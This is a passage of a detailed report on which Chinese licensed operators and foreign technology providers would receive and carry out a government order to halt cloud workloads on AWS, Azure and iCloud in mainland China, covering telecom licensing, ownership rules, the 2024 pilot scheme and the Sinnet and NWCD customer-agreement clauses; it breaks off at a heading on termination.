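# Foreign Cloud Services in China: Who Would Receive and Carry Out a Government Order to Halt Workloads

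## Cloud regions, their operators and what an order to halt means

A Chinese authority that wanted to stop computing work on an Amazon or Microsoft cloud in China would be dealing with a service run by a Chinese company. Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft Azure and Apple's iCloud are all sold in mainland China under this arrangement. The Chinese company holds the telecom licence, signs the contract with the customer and operates the service, while the American company supplies the software and expertise. They divide the work this way because a cloud provider in China needs a value-added telecom permit. Microsoft told prospective Azure customers that only locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment could apply for one.

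The contracts therefore point to the Chinese company as the natural recipient of an order. However, one company may be legally bound to obey, while another has the technical means to stop the machines and a third owns the technology. Contracts and company statements document this division of labour fairly well, but how an order would pass between the companies must mostly be inferred from the contracts, Chinese law and a few recorded cases.

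### Workloads, regions and control planes

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network instead of buying machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute, is the standard reference. It defines the cloud as on-demand access to a shared pool of networks, servers, storage and applications, which customers can take up and give back quickly. Because many customers' work runs side by side on the same equipment, officials who removed a server might cut off several other customers and still miss most of the work they meant to stop.

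A workload is a piece of computing work running on rented servers, such as a website, a database or the training or running of an AI model. The workloads in AWS's *Definitions* range from a static website to systems with several data stores and many components, and include online shops and the server side of a mobile app. Someone would therefore have to translate an order to stop "the app of company X" into a list of particular servers, databases and storage volumes before anyone could act on it.

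A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area, sold and managed as a unit. AWS builds each region from at least three "Availability Zones", which are physically separate clusters of data centres, each with its own power, cooling and security. This design is meant to keep customers' work going when one site fails, so cutting the power at a single site would not reliably halt a region and might not even halt one well-designed workload.

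The control plane is the software through which servers, accounts and permissions are created, changed and stopped. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, when a customer launches a virtual server, the control plane finds a physical machine with spare capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares a storage volume, generates credentials and adds the security rules. Deleting the server is also a control-plane action. The running server belongs to a separate component that AWS calls the data plane, which does the service's actual work.

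That separation suggests two different ways to interfere with a customer. Locking the customer out of the control plane prevents new servers from starting, but those already running can continue. To stop them, someone with sufficient permissions has to shut them down through the control plane, or someone has to cut their power or network connection. Who could carry out a halt therefore depends largely on who holds those permissions and who can enter the building.

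AWS also groups its regions into partitions, each with its own system for managing identities and access. The Chinese regions form their own partition. AWS's *Partitions* describes a "hard boundary" between partitions, meaning that credentials from one do not work in another. An administrator at a multinational who holds a global AWS account therefore cannot use it to switch off a server in Beijing. This rule applies to customers' credentials and does not establish what access Amazon's own engineers might have.

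### Buildings, machines, software and service

A cloud service needs buildings, machines, software and day-to-day operation. One company can provide all four, but in China different companies tend to provide them, and the three foreign services divide them differently.

In November 2017, Amazon announced that it was selling the equipment behind its first Chinese region to Beijing Sinnet Technology, the partner that operated the region, because, it said, Chinese law bars foreign companies from "owning or operating certain technology" for cloud services. Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Announces New China Region, but AWS Isn’t the Provider* reported the sale that December, when a second region opened in Ningxia under another Chinese operator. Amazon kept the software, and AWS still agreed to give Sinnet "technology, guidance, and expertise", while Sinnet offered the customer agreement, billed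 customers and received their payments.

Microsoft licenses its technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, which operates the local data centres. Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China*, which describes a device-management service built on Azure, states that Microsoft "doesn't operate the service itself".

At least three companies have helped provide iCloud in mainland China. In July 2017, Apple and Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a state-owned data company, agreed to invest $1 billion in a data centre in Guizhou province, which GCBD manages with technical support from Apple. GCBD took over the iCloud service for mainland accounts on 28 February 2018, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). In July 2018, China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, announced that GCBD had moved Chinese customers' iCloud data onto its Tianyi servers,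 and MacRumors (2018) reported that Apple had confirmed the change. At that point, Apple had written the software, GCBD ran the service and China Telecom supplied the servers. Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* still allow GCBD to store content on its own servers or those of third-party providers. An authority that wanted iCloud data taken offline might in principle go to the company hosting the servers instead of GCBD.

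In all these cases, "licensed operator" means the Chinese company that holds the telecom licence, signs the customer contract and runs the service. "Technology provider" means the foreign company, or its affiliate, that supplies the licensed operator with software and expertise.

| Foreign company | Licensed operator | Place | What is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Beijing Sinnet Technology ("Sinnet") | Beijing and adjacent areas | AWS: servers, storage, databases and AI tools for businesses and developers |
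| Amazon | Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology ("NWCD") | Ningxia, in north-central China | AWS: much the same range, plus a marketplace for other companies' products |
| Microsoft | Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology ("21Vianet") | Mainland China; five regions since March 2022 | Azure: servers, storage and other cloud services for businesses, with Office 365 and other Microsoft software alongside |
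| Apple | AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology ("GCBD") | Data centre in Guizhou province | iCloud: storage, backup, photos and mail for individuals |

An order has to name a legal person, and the operators' short names can obscure which company that is. According to Microsoft, the company customers know as 21Vianet is Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center. Apple's terms use "GCBD" for AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology, but Liu (2025), in *Chairman of Apple’s Sole iCloud Operator in China Is Probed by Regulators*, names Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Group as the exclusive operator. An official could plausibly address an order to the contracting company or to the group.

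iCloud is the odd one out in another way. Its customers are mostly people with phones, and they store things on it; they do not rent servers to run programs of their own. "Stopping a workload" there means suspending someone's storage, backups and mail. It belongs with the other two because the same body of Chinese cloud rules produced it and because the roles divide along similar lines.

All three arrangements have lasted. Azure opened in China in March 2014 with two regions, and Microsoft counted five in 2022. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *Microsoft China is now 1.5% of revenue, and 15 offices gone*, that Microsoft discussed leaving the country in 2023 but has no current plan to do so, although China brought in only 1.5% of its revenue as of 2024. Sinnet and NWCD were still running the two AWS regions in November 2026, and Amazon was adding services to both.

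### Three sizes of halt order

A "halt order" here means any binding instruction from a Chinese authority to stop one customer's workloads, a class of workloads or a whole region. It is not a term of Chinese law. Stopping each of these requires different knowledge and tools, so the company best placed to comply may depend on the order's scope.

An order against one customer would name that customer, and the licensed operators know their customers' names. A company that wants an AWS account in China must produce a Chinese business licence and pass an identity check, and AWS's *Amazon Web Services FAQs* state that Sinnet is "responsible for content hosted" in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia. Azure customers who buy through a reseller also sign an agreement with 21Vianet. Matching the name in an order to an account should therefore be routine, and any cloud operator needs some way to suspend accounts,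 if only for customers who do not pay. A complication specific to AWS is that customers may use both Chinese regions, which have separate operators. If a company has servers in both, an order to Sinnet alone could leave the servers in Ningxia running.

Halting a class of workloads, such as AI services, is harder, because somebody has to decide what falls into the class. Some AI workloads are easy to identify because they run on named products. Amazon now sells Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running AI agents, in both Chinese regions, and customers there can also obtain AI models from other companies, according to IT168's *亚马逊云科技宣布在华三大能力升级 助力全球化企业智赢AI时代* (2026). Whoever controls the product catalogue could withdraw such a product from all customers at once. But a company may also rent plain servers and train or run its own model on them. The operator can see what kind of machine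 the customer has rented and how heavily it is being used. If the machine has AI chips, that strongly suggests an AI workload, but the same chips are also used for scientific computing and graphics. To be certain, the operator would have to inspect the work or ask the customer.

The catalogue is also large. IT168 reported more than 2,800 services and features in the Chinese AWS regions, 277 of them new in 2026. Amazon designed these products and knows how they depend on one another, so a licensed operator would probably want its technology provider's help most if it were ordered to remove some and keep the rest working.

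A whole-region halt would stop everything, including hospitals and online shops, so the operator would not need to sort customers or products. It could in principle disconnect the networks or turn off the power at every site, neither of which requires the foreign company's software. The harm to bystanders would be far greater than in the other cases, which is a reason to expect such an order only in an extreme situation. An authority that wanted to stop all AWS service on the mainland would have to order both Sinnet and NWCD to halt, while for Azure it would need to order only 21Vianet.

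### The authorities

Four kinds of Chinese authority come up repeatedly in what follows:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues and polices telecom licences.
- Its provincial communications administrations supervise telecom companies within each province and handle the registration of websites.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and many AI services.
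- The public security organs, meaning the police from the Ministry of Public Security down to local bureaus, investigate crimes and oversee the security of computer networks.

Some of these bodies already deal with the clouds routinely. Anyone who hosts a non-commercial website on AWS in China must file a record of it with the government, and AWS describes Sinnet and NWCD as the licensed providers responsible for supporting and verifying these filings in their regions. *The Complete Guide to Microsoft Azure China*, by AppInChina, a firm that sells market-entry services, tells owners of public websites to file separately with the local public security bureau (the police) within 30 days of going live. Microsoft says that an organisation authorised by the Ministry of Public Security has assessed Azure's security.

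Requests for data are another clue to who would receive an order. When GCBD took over iCloud in China, Amnesty International expected investigators who wanted a user's information to go to GCBD, which would have a legal duty to hand it over and few ways, if any, to refuse. The legal powers to demand data and to stop a service may differ, but if the police went to GCBD for a user's data, they would probably also go there to have the account suspended.

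### Mainland regions only

The question concerns cloud regions in mainland China. It excludes Hong Kong, although Hong Kong is part of the country, because AWS runs its region there, like the one in Taipei, according to its standard global practice, without the licensed operator that mainland regions have.

Overseas regions that Chinese companies rent are outside it as well, and they are a growing business. The managing director of AWS Hong Kong said in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms Go Global in Months, Not Years* that Chinese AI firms now expand abroad in months, where they once took years. In November 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mostly to use OpenAI's models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). If such work runs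 on servers abroad, 21Vianet has no part in it, and a Chinese authority that wanted it stopped would probably tell ByteDance, as the customer, to stop.

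## The licence rule that keeps foreign companies from running a cloud

Chinese companies run these clouds only partly because of the 50% limit on foreign ownership that Microsoft cited to its customers. China also treats cloud computing as a data centre service, and it closed those services to most foreign investors, even as minority shareholders. A pilot scheme has allowed full foreign ownership in four places since 2024, but there is no public sign that Amazon, Microsoft or Apple has used it.

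### Why a cloud needs a telecom licence

The Telecommunications Regulations, which China's cabinet issued in 2000, divide telecom services into two classes. Basic services are public networks, data transmission and voice calls. Value-added services use those networks to provide services such as information or data processing. Wang and Qiu, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons who surveyed the cloud rules in 2013, explained that a company needs a specific licence for each category of service. They expected most cloud services to count as value-added, because customers reach them over the internet.

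That requirement still stands. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits for Data Center*, a law firm's guide to the 2024 reforms, any company that offers value-added services to the Chinese public from servers in China needs a licence from MIIT, the telecom ministry, for the relevant category. MIIT lists the categories in a catalogue and gives each one a code. Five of them matter here:

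- B11 is internet data centre (IDC) services, which include cloud computing.
- B12 is content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites and videos close to their users.
- B14 is internet access.
- B21 is online data and transaction processing, which includes e-commerce marketplaces.
- B25 is information services, such as app stores, search engines and social media.

The catalogue's 2003 edition had no separate category for cloud computing. A cloud provider needed a licence only if part of its service matched an existing category, such as IDC. Otherwise, in theory, it only had to file a record with MIIT's provincial branch. Wang and Qiu consulted the ministry and learned that no procedure for such filings existed in practice.

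MIIT closed this gap with a new edition, issued on 28 December 2015 and effective from 1 March 2016, that added a sub-category to IDC services called "internet resource collaboration services". Stratford, Chen and Luo (2016) translated its definition in *How China's Draft Regulations Will Control Cloud Services*. It covers the use of data-centre equipment and resources to provide three things over the internet or another network: data storage, environments for developing internet applications, and the deployment and management of those applications. Users must also share the resources and be able to scale up their use as needed. This is close to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of the cloud, and Stratford and colleagues thought it could conceivably cover any cloud software.

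Huang (2016), in *China Makes Updates to Catalog of Telecommunication Business*, classified the main kinds of cloud service separately. Renting out virtual servers already fitted the old idea of a data centre business, which leases equipment, space and bandwidth. Platforms for building and running software most likely belong in the new sub-category. Finished software sold over the internet is harder to classify. A cautious lawyer would treat it as an IDC service if it stores customers' data or manages their operations, but some products could arguably count as information services under B25. On this reading, the core services of AWS and Azure plainly require an IDC licence. iCloud probably does too, since data storage is the first item in the definition.

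The licence can be provincial or national. Bird & Bird's *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)* explains that an operator whose facilities are all in one province applies to the local telecom authority, while one whose business spans several provinces applies to MIIT. A company that only leases out buildings, with their power supply, cooling and fire protection, does not need an IDC licence. A licensed operator may therefore rent its data centre from a landlord that has no licence.

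### The 50% cap and the stricter rule for data centres

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised to open some value-added telecom services to foreign companies, which could hold up to 50% of a business. These services included email, voicemail, online information retrieval and electronic data interchange, but not data centres, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun pointed out in *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（三）*. China also keeps a "negative list" of sectors in which it restricts foreign investment. The 2019 edition limited foreign investors in telecom to the services that China had promised to open, and capped their share of value-added businesses at 50%, with some exceptions.

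A foreign investor could therefore hold no more than half the shares, and only in a service that China had agreed to open. Cloud was not one of those services, so reducing the foreign stake, even to 10%, would not have helped. Morrison Foerster describes the B11 licence as generally unavailable to a company with "any degree of foreign investment". Microsoft's explanation fits value-added licences in general but understates how strict the data centre rule was.

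*Breaking barriers*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes two exceptions that existed before the pilot scheme. Qualified investors from Hong Kong or Macau could hold up to 50% of an IDC business anywhere on the mainland under the CEPA trade agreement. Any foreign investor could set up a wholly owned data centre company in the island province of Hainan, but the company had to keep its facilities there and could serve only customers in Hainan or outside China. Neither exception would have let an American company run a cloud in its own name for customers across the mainland.

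Even the Hong Kong exception produced few licences. In 2008, MIIT stopped issuing IDC licences to anyone as part of a campaign against online obscenity. It lifted the freeze almost five years later, in December 2012, but only for investors from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. In January 2016, Huang wrote that MIIT had still given no IDC licence to a company with foreign investment, "except one or two from Hong Kong".

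Wang and Qiu wrote that foreign companies also could not lawfully supply telecom services to mainland customers from abroad, even in categories China had opened to them. They first had to establish a business in the country, which made them subject to the ownership rules.

Other parts of the telecom market opened much further. Wang and Qiu counted about 28 foreign-invested companies that had obtained any Chinese telecom licence between 2003 and late 2013. By September 2024 there were 2,220. MIIT gave that figure in a Q&A that the trade newspaper China Electronics News printed alongside 齐 (2024), in *我国增值电信业务扩大开放商机多*. The ministry added that China had opened eight of its ten value-added categories, four more than it had promised the WTO, and had abolished the ownership limit in four of the eight. Data centres remained closed to investors from outside mainland China, except those from Hong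 Kong and Macau.

Some of the legal texts have changed since the early surveys. 卢 and 李 (2024), in *《关于开展增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点工作的通告》快评*, list the main sources of the ownership rules as the Foreign Investment Law, the national and free-trade-zone negative lists, and a regulation on foreign-invested telecom companies that the government revised in 2022. The detailed conditions for joint ventures that Wang and Qiu described, such as the foreign investor's track record in the business, may therefore be out of date. The ownership limits still apply outside the pilot areas, and Jiang (2026), in *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs*, reported in June 2026 that the easing was still confined to those areas.

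### Joint ventures, cooperation and control by contract

Foreign companies have had three ways to take part in Chinese telecom businesses that they could not own outright. These arrangements differ mainly in who controls the licence holder.

In a joint venture, the foreign company owns part of the licence holder. It has votes and a share of the profits, but with 50% or less it cannot outvote its Chinese partner. Foreign companies can form joint ventures for many value-added services, but only the qualified Hong Kong and Macau investors could form them for data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple therefore could not take half the shares in a data centre venture with a Chinese partner.

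Under commercial cooperation, the foreign company owns no stake in the licence holder. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple use some version of this model, which White & Case describes as common among foreign cloud providers. The foreign company receives part of the revenue as licence or service fees in return for its brand and technical support.

The third structure is the variable interest entity (VIE), in which a foreign investor controls a Chinese company through contracts instead of shares. For a data centre, the investor typically sets up a wholly owned Chinese subsidiary, which owns the buildings and equipment. A separate company, owned by Chinese founders or by people acting on the investor's behalf, holds the IDC licence and leases the assets from the subsidiary. Other contracts let the investor vote the owners' shares and collect most of the economic benefit. White & Case reports that VIEs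 are used particularly by data centre companies listed on foreign stock exchanges.

| Structure | Who holds the IDC licence | What gives the foreign company influence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | A company with Chinese and foreign shareholders | Up to 50% of the shares | For data centres, open only to qualified Hong Kong and Macau investors |
| Commercial cooperation | An independent Chinese company | Its technology, its brand and the terms of the contract | The Chinese company runs the service |
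| Variable interest entity | A company owned on paper by Chinese founders or nominees | Contracts that give it control, and often ownership of the equipment | Control is only as secure as the contracts |

In both a VIE and the cooperation model, a company with no foreign shareholders holds the licence. The foreign side has much more power in a VIE, where it owns the machines and can direct the licence holder. Amazon's arrangement in Beijing is nearly the opposite, since Amazon sold the equipment to Sinnet in 2017 and kept the software.

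The American companies' reasons for preferring cooperation can only be inferred. A VIE would have given them more control but made them the real operators of a service they were not allowed to operate. That may have seemed too risky for companies so well known to the regulator. Cooperation at least matched the formal rule, because the licence holder did the work that the licence covered.

The legality of Microsoft's agreement with 21Vianet was not entirely settled. Wang and Qiu considered whether the authorities might treat the agreement as a way of evading the ownership rules. They thought a challenge unlikely because the Shanghai city government had signed it too. Other foreign companies could not necessarily count on the same protection.

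### The draft notice of 2016

MIIT turned to these partnerships on 25 November 2016, when it published a draft notice on business conduct in the cloud market and invited comments until 24 December. A foreign investor that wanted to operate a cloud would have to set up a foreign-invested telecom company and obtain a licence, as the law firm Hunton summarised it. The draft then set limits on what a licensed operator could do with a technical partner:

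- The operator could not lease or transfer its telecom licence to the partner in any form.
- It had to sign contracts with customers directly.
- It could not market the service under the partner's trademark and brand alone.
- It could not unlawfully give the partner users' personal information or network data.

Lawyers read another restriction in the draft differently. Stratford and colleagues understood it to prohibit operators from providing their partners with resources, premises or facilities. In Hunton's summary, the ban applied only where the help would "facilitate illegal operations". This matters because a technology provider can hardly support a cloud without some access to the operator's systems or sites. On the narrower reading, ordinary technical cooperation could continue.

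The draft would also have required the operator to monitor how users used its network, report violations to the authorities and cooperate with security inspections. An operator that wanted to close its service would have had to give the government three months' notice and announce the closure publicly to users. The big telecom carriers could not supply bandwidth, internet addresses or other network resources to anyone running a data centre service without a licence, so a foreign company that tried to operate without a licensed partner could have lost its internet connection.

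Stratford and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burlington in Beijing, objected that these terms called into question "most if not all" existing partnerships between technology companies and IDC operators, and expected that the companies would have to restructure them. They also criticised a rule that would have sent all traffic between a Chinese cloud and foreign websites through the official international gateways, with no leased lines or virtual private networks. They considered this impractical because both Chinese and foreign companies widely used such private connections. They also warned of practical difficulties with keeping facilities and data onshore, with the three-month notice period and with a ban on using personal information after a customer had left.

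In the US-China Business Council's *Joint Comments to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, five American industry groups supported the government's interest in clarifying the rules for cloud operators and recommended specific changes to the draft. The groups were the council, the American Chamber of Commerce in China, the software association BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the United States Information Technology Office.

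It is unclear whether MIIT ever adopted the notice. Hunton reported at the time that the ministry had not announced a date for a final version and that the text might still change substantially. White & Case described the cooperation model in 2025 without mentioning the notice, which would be strange if it were in force, although a short briefing might leave it out.

The three American services nevertheless fit the draft's main terms. The Chinese operators sign the customer contracts, and names such as "Intune operated by 21Vianet" and "iCloud operated by GCBD" include the Chinese company alongside the foreign brand. Amazon sold its Beijing equipment a year after the draft appeared, and GCBD took over iCloud three months after that. The timing suggests that the draft, or the policy behind it, influenced both companies. That influence cannot fully explain the arrangements, because 21Vianet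 had been operating Azure since 2014. MIIT may partly have been writing down a model it already accepted.

### The pilot scheme

In April 2024, MIIT launched a pilot scheme and promised to remove foreign ownership limits on several value-added services in approved areas (工业和信息化部, 2024). These services are data centres, content delivery networks, internet access, online data and transaction processing, and some information services. The scheme did not cover online news, publishing, audiovisual services or internet culture businesses.

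According to White & Case, the scheme covers all of Beijing and Shenzhen, but only the Pudong New Area and the Lin-gang Special Area in Shanghai. It also covers all of Hainan except Sansha, a municipality of small islands in the South China Sea.

The conditions are in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点方案*, a plan attached to the circular. A participating company must register in a pilot area and keep its service facilities, owned or rented, in that area. A Chinese company with a national IDC licence can build data centres in several provinces. White & Case explains that a foreign company that wants data centres in both Beijing and Shanghai must set up a company in each city and obtain two approvals.

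Companies first apply to the local communications administration, which may inspect the site with MIIT, and MIIT makes the final decision. Successful applicants receive a "pilot approval" instead of an ordinary IDC licence. White & Case presumes that the two have the same legal effect and expects the approval to last five years, as the licence does. A pilot approval would let the foreign company's own subsidiary replace the licensed operator, and the subsidiary would then be the likely recipient of a halt order.

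MIIT may also reduce the range of services allowed in a pilot area, or end the pilot early, if companies there often break the law, if risks build up or if the authorities cannot guarantee adequate security supervision. The area would then have to organise the companies to move existing users elsewhere and close their accounts. Morrison Foerster had not seen such explicit language in earlier market openings and warned that it might deter cautious investors. A cloud provider takes years to earn back what it spends on buildings and machines, and in that time it could lose its permission because of other companies' violations.

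#### From 13 approvals to 166

MIIT formally started the scheme on 23 October 2024. Within a week, officials in Lin-gang had accepted applications from seven foreign companies, according to *Shanghai's Lingang Accepts First Foreign Firms' Requests to Provide Value-Added Telecoms Services* (Xu, 2024).

The first 13 approvals followed on 28 February 2025. Beijing and Shanghai had four each, Shenzhen three and Hainan two, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025). MLex's *T-Systems, HSBC Fintech among 13 companies approved for telecom pilot in China* (2025) named five of the recipients: Deutsche Telekom's T-Systems, HSBC Fintech, Siemens Digital Industries, the Hong Kong telecom company PCCW and a Chinese subsidiary of Airbus. White & Case also named Dun & Bradstreet, and learned from MIIT and its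 local branches that most of the 13 had permission for information services. None appeared to be a data centre operator.

On 3 June 2026, MIIT announced that the total had reached 166. This was a large increase in sixteen months, but still only about 5% of the more than 3,100 foreign-invested telecom companies in China. MIIT said the approved companies could provide data centre, internet access and information services, but did not publish how many had permission for each. The number of foreign companies that can run a cloud could therefore be far smaller than 166.

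Yang Guang, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia whom Jiang interviewed, expected little effect on the domestic market, because competition in the newly opened services was already fierce and the scheme covered so few places. The approvals could still be very useful to individual multinationals, because an approved company may deploy its own data centres in China. That could matter to a manufacturer such as Siemens even if it never competes with the large Chinese clouds.

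#### Where approved companies may sell

Official reports of the June 2026 announcement differ on where the 166 companies may do business. The English report from Xinhua, the state news agency, *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026), describes them as providing all these services "throughout China". The agency's Chinese report, 新华网's *166家外资企业获增值电信业务经营试点批复* (2026), does not contain that phrase. China Daily's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026) describes them as approved to operate "in key pilot zones".

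The ministry's plan resolves most of the conflict. The company and its facilities must be inside one pilot area, but it may sell to customers anywhere in the country, except for internet access, which it may provide only within its own area. A foreign-owned data centre in Shanghai could serve a customer in Sichuan, but its owner could not open a second site in Sichuan.

The scheme covers public cloud services. In its October 2024 questions and answers, MIIT stated that it was opening data centre services and their sub-category, internet resource collaboration, to capital from beyond Hong Kong and Macau for the first time. The 2015 catalogue put cloud computing in that sub-category. Mondaq's *Wholly foreign owned cloud service in China becomes feasible* drew the same conclusion, but added that a company permitted to enter would still have to weigh the cost of running the business alone and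 the burden of complying with Chinese rules.

The scheme had not spread beyond the original four areas by late 2026. MIIT said in its circular that it would announce any additional areas separately. The government committed in its 2026 work report to expanding the telecom pilots further, as 经济参考报's *电信领域有序扩大开放 166家外企获经营试点批复* (2026) reported, but MIIT's June announcement still listed only Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. In November 2026, MIIT, the internet regulator CAC and the state planning commission issued a joint plan for new communications networks. The passage published in 第一财经's *三部门：稳妥有序推进增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点* (2026) calls for "steady and orderly" progress with the pilot and names no new areas.

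### Whether Amazon, Microsoft or Apple could use the scheme

No official announcement names Amazon, Microsoft or Apple as an applicant or an approved company. Any of them could still have applied, because MIIT did not identify the companies when it announced the 166 approvals. White & Case mentions one large American applicant, Tesla. Sinnet and NWCD were still operating the AWS regions in November 2026, so Amazon has probably not replaced them with its own subsidiary.

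The geographical conditions would make it difficult for foreign companies to simply take over running their services. The AWS region in Ningxia and Apple's data centre in Guizhou are outside the pilot areas, so neither company could use a pilot approval to run those sites itself. Even the AWS Beijing region might not qualify as it stands, because it extends into areas adjacent to the city. For Azure, Microsoft would need a separate company and approval in each pilot area, and 21Vianet or another Chinese operator would have to keep running any sites elsewhere.

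It would be easier to build a new region inside one pilot area and sell from it to the whole country. White & Case argues that direct ownership gives foreign investors more effective control and reduces their administrative costs and regulatory uncertainty. But the foreign company would have to buy or lease a data centre, compete with its own Chinese partner for customers and accept that MIIT might end the pilot. China contributes so little to Microsoft's revenue that the company may see no reason to make that investment.

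## Amazon Web Services: Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia

Sinnet and NWCD each operate one of Amazon's two mainland regions, and both publish their customer contracts. Those contracts let either company suspend a customer immediately, or end the contract if an authority asks. In 2017, acting on government instructions, Sinnet told customers to delete unapproved software, and one of its employees said it would shut down services if it found customers using the software. Both regions now run AI workloads, so the two companies could have to carry out an order to halt AI work.

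### How Amazon built the arrangement

The Beijing region existed by the spring of 2014. AWS's *Document history* dates the first edition of Amazon's guide to its Chinese cloud to 10 April that year, and that edition compared the services available in Beijing with those elsewhere. The region may have opened to all customers later, since cloud companies often admit a selected group first.

The date Sinnet became the operator is less clear. Reuters' *Amazon’s China Partner Tells Users to Stop Using Illegal VPNs* (2017), published on 2 August, describes it as the operator of AWS in China. Sinnet agreed to buy the region's equipment only in November, for more than $300 million according to Capacity Media, or about 2 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time. So for at least three months, Sinnet ran the cloud on Amazon's machines. The sale apparently did not change Sinnet's role as operator.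 Amazon kept the technology, and current customer agreements still describe Amazon companies as developing and maintaining it.

Amazon cited a legal bar as the reason for the sale. Capacity Media, relying on Reuters, also pointed to data laws from June 2017 that required foreign firms to hand parts of their hardware to local partners. The licence rules alone cannot explain the sale's timing because they were much older. The new laws or the draft notice that MIIT had published a year earlier may have prompted it.

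The Ningxia region opened in December 2017, on the 11th according to AWS's change log. That date fits Capacity Media's report on the opening, which dates the Beijing sale to "last month". The same log lists Redshift, a data-analysis product, in both regions in September 2017, but that entry probably reflects early preparation or a later edit.

*Now Open*, AWS's launch announcement, says NWCD was founded in 2015 and describes it as a licensed provider of data centre and cloud services. Its founder, Edward Tian, said it had been one of Amazon's strategic partners since Amazon first entered China. The Beijing region is older than NWCD, so he was presumably counting his earlier dealings with Amazon.

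Local officials were closely involved in Ningxia. Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, said Amazon was opening the region jointly with the Ningxia government. The launch publicity also quoted the Communist Party secretary of the city of Zhongwei, who hoped to build a local cloud industry. Officials who had promoted the region might be reluctant to see it stopped, but MIIT and the national police would probably not need their agreement to halt it.

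### Who owns the operators and the machines

Sinnet is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. NWCD's ownership is harder to establish, and Amazon's launch announcement does not name NWCD's shareholders. Amazon is very unlikely to own shares in either company, because the licence rule barred even minority American investment in data centre services. Amazon describes its relationship with NWCD as a "strategic technology collaboration", which fits the cooperation model.

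Sinnet has owned the equipment in Beijing since the 2017 sale. There is no comparable record of who owns the equipment in Ningxia, but the likely owner is NWCD or another Chinese company. Amazon had said publicly that Chinese law prevented it from owning such equipment in Beijing, and the same law would have applied in Ningxia a month later.

The operators' contracts do not show whether they own all the buildings and machines they use. Sinnet's agreement defines its network as the buildings, servers and other equipment in China "within our control", which could include things it rents. Both operators' agreements also mention partners that may supply them with "software, hardware, facilities or other technology".

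### What the customer agreements allow

NWCD calls itself Western Cloud Data in its contracts. The customer agreements of Sinnet (2025) and Western Cloud Data (2025) both date from 13 January 2025 and contain the same clauses on government requests, suspension and termination.

#### Who provides the service

Under clause 1.1, the operator runs the service, not the "technical providers". They develop and maintain the technology, but they are not parties to the contract, which gives customers no rights against them. If Sinnet shut down a customer's servers, the customer could not use this agreement to make a claim against Amazon.

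Sinnet's agreement names Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing) Co., Ltd. and its affiliates as the technical providers. Chinese officials could therefore contact an Amazon company in Beijing directly, and a customer contract could not stop them. But that company has not promised customers any service, whereas Sinnet and NWCD have accepted responsibility for running one.

#### Requests from the authorities

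In clause 1.4, the operator promises not to disclose customers' content or move it out of the Chinese network, except where necessary to comply with the law, "China Compliance Procedures" or requests from government authorities. The operator may look at the content for the same reasons, and also to maintain or provide the service.

The word "requests" covers more than court orders and formal decisions, and the clause contains no promise to challenge a request that seems excessive. The operator must tell the customer about a legal order unless this would break the law, breach the compliance procedures or go against the authority's request. An official could therefore keep a demand secret by asking the operator not to mention it.

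Section 12 of Sinnet's agreement defines China Compliance Procedures as any compliance procedures that Chinese law requires for the services. Sinnet may change them "in our sole discretion in accordance with applicable law". The definition doesn't list the procedures, but they presumably include obtaining government approvals, because a missing approval counts as a failure to comply under the suspension clause. If the rules changed, Sinnet could adopt a new procedure and apply it to existing customers without renegotiating their contracts.

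#### Immediate suspension

Clause 4.1 lets the operator suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of several grounds applies. These grounds include use that may break the law, fail to follow the compliance procedures, create a security risk, harm other customers or expose the operator to liability. They also include unpaid bills, serious breaches of contract and insolvency.

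Having to give notice would hardly delay a suspension. Sinnet can post a notice on the website or send an email, and under its agreement an email counts as received when sent, even if the customer never sees it.

The grounds do not include a government order, so the operator would have to fit the order under one of those listed. That would be easy if the customer had broken the law. If officials instead ordered a halt to a whole class of AI workloads, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong, the operator could still argue that it would face liability for continuing to serve them.

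The contract describes suspension as a loss of the right to use the service but does not specify what happens to servers already running. Customers still owe charges they run up while suspended, which suggests that some resources, such as stored data, may stay in place.

#### Suspension in both regions

Clause 4.1(d) lets either operator suspend a customer's account once the other has done so, without finding a separate violation. Customers also agree that the operators may tell each other about suspensions and share account information. An order to Sinnet could therefore lead to suspension in both regions without an order to NWCD.

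Under the clause, the second operator "may" suspend the customer but does not have to. The clause also applies only to services the customer uses through the same account, so a corporate group whose subsidiaries hold separate accounts might keep some of its servers unless the order named each subsidiary. Companies can group their accounts under a main account, and if Sinnet suspends the main account for unpaid bills, every account billed through it is suspended as well. That rule does not apply to suspensions for other reasons.

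#### Immediate termination

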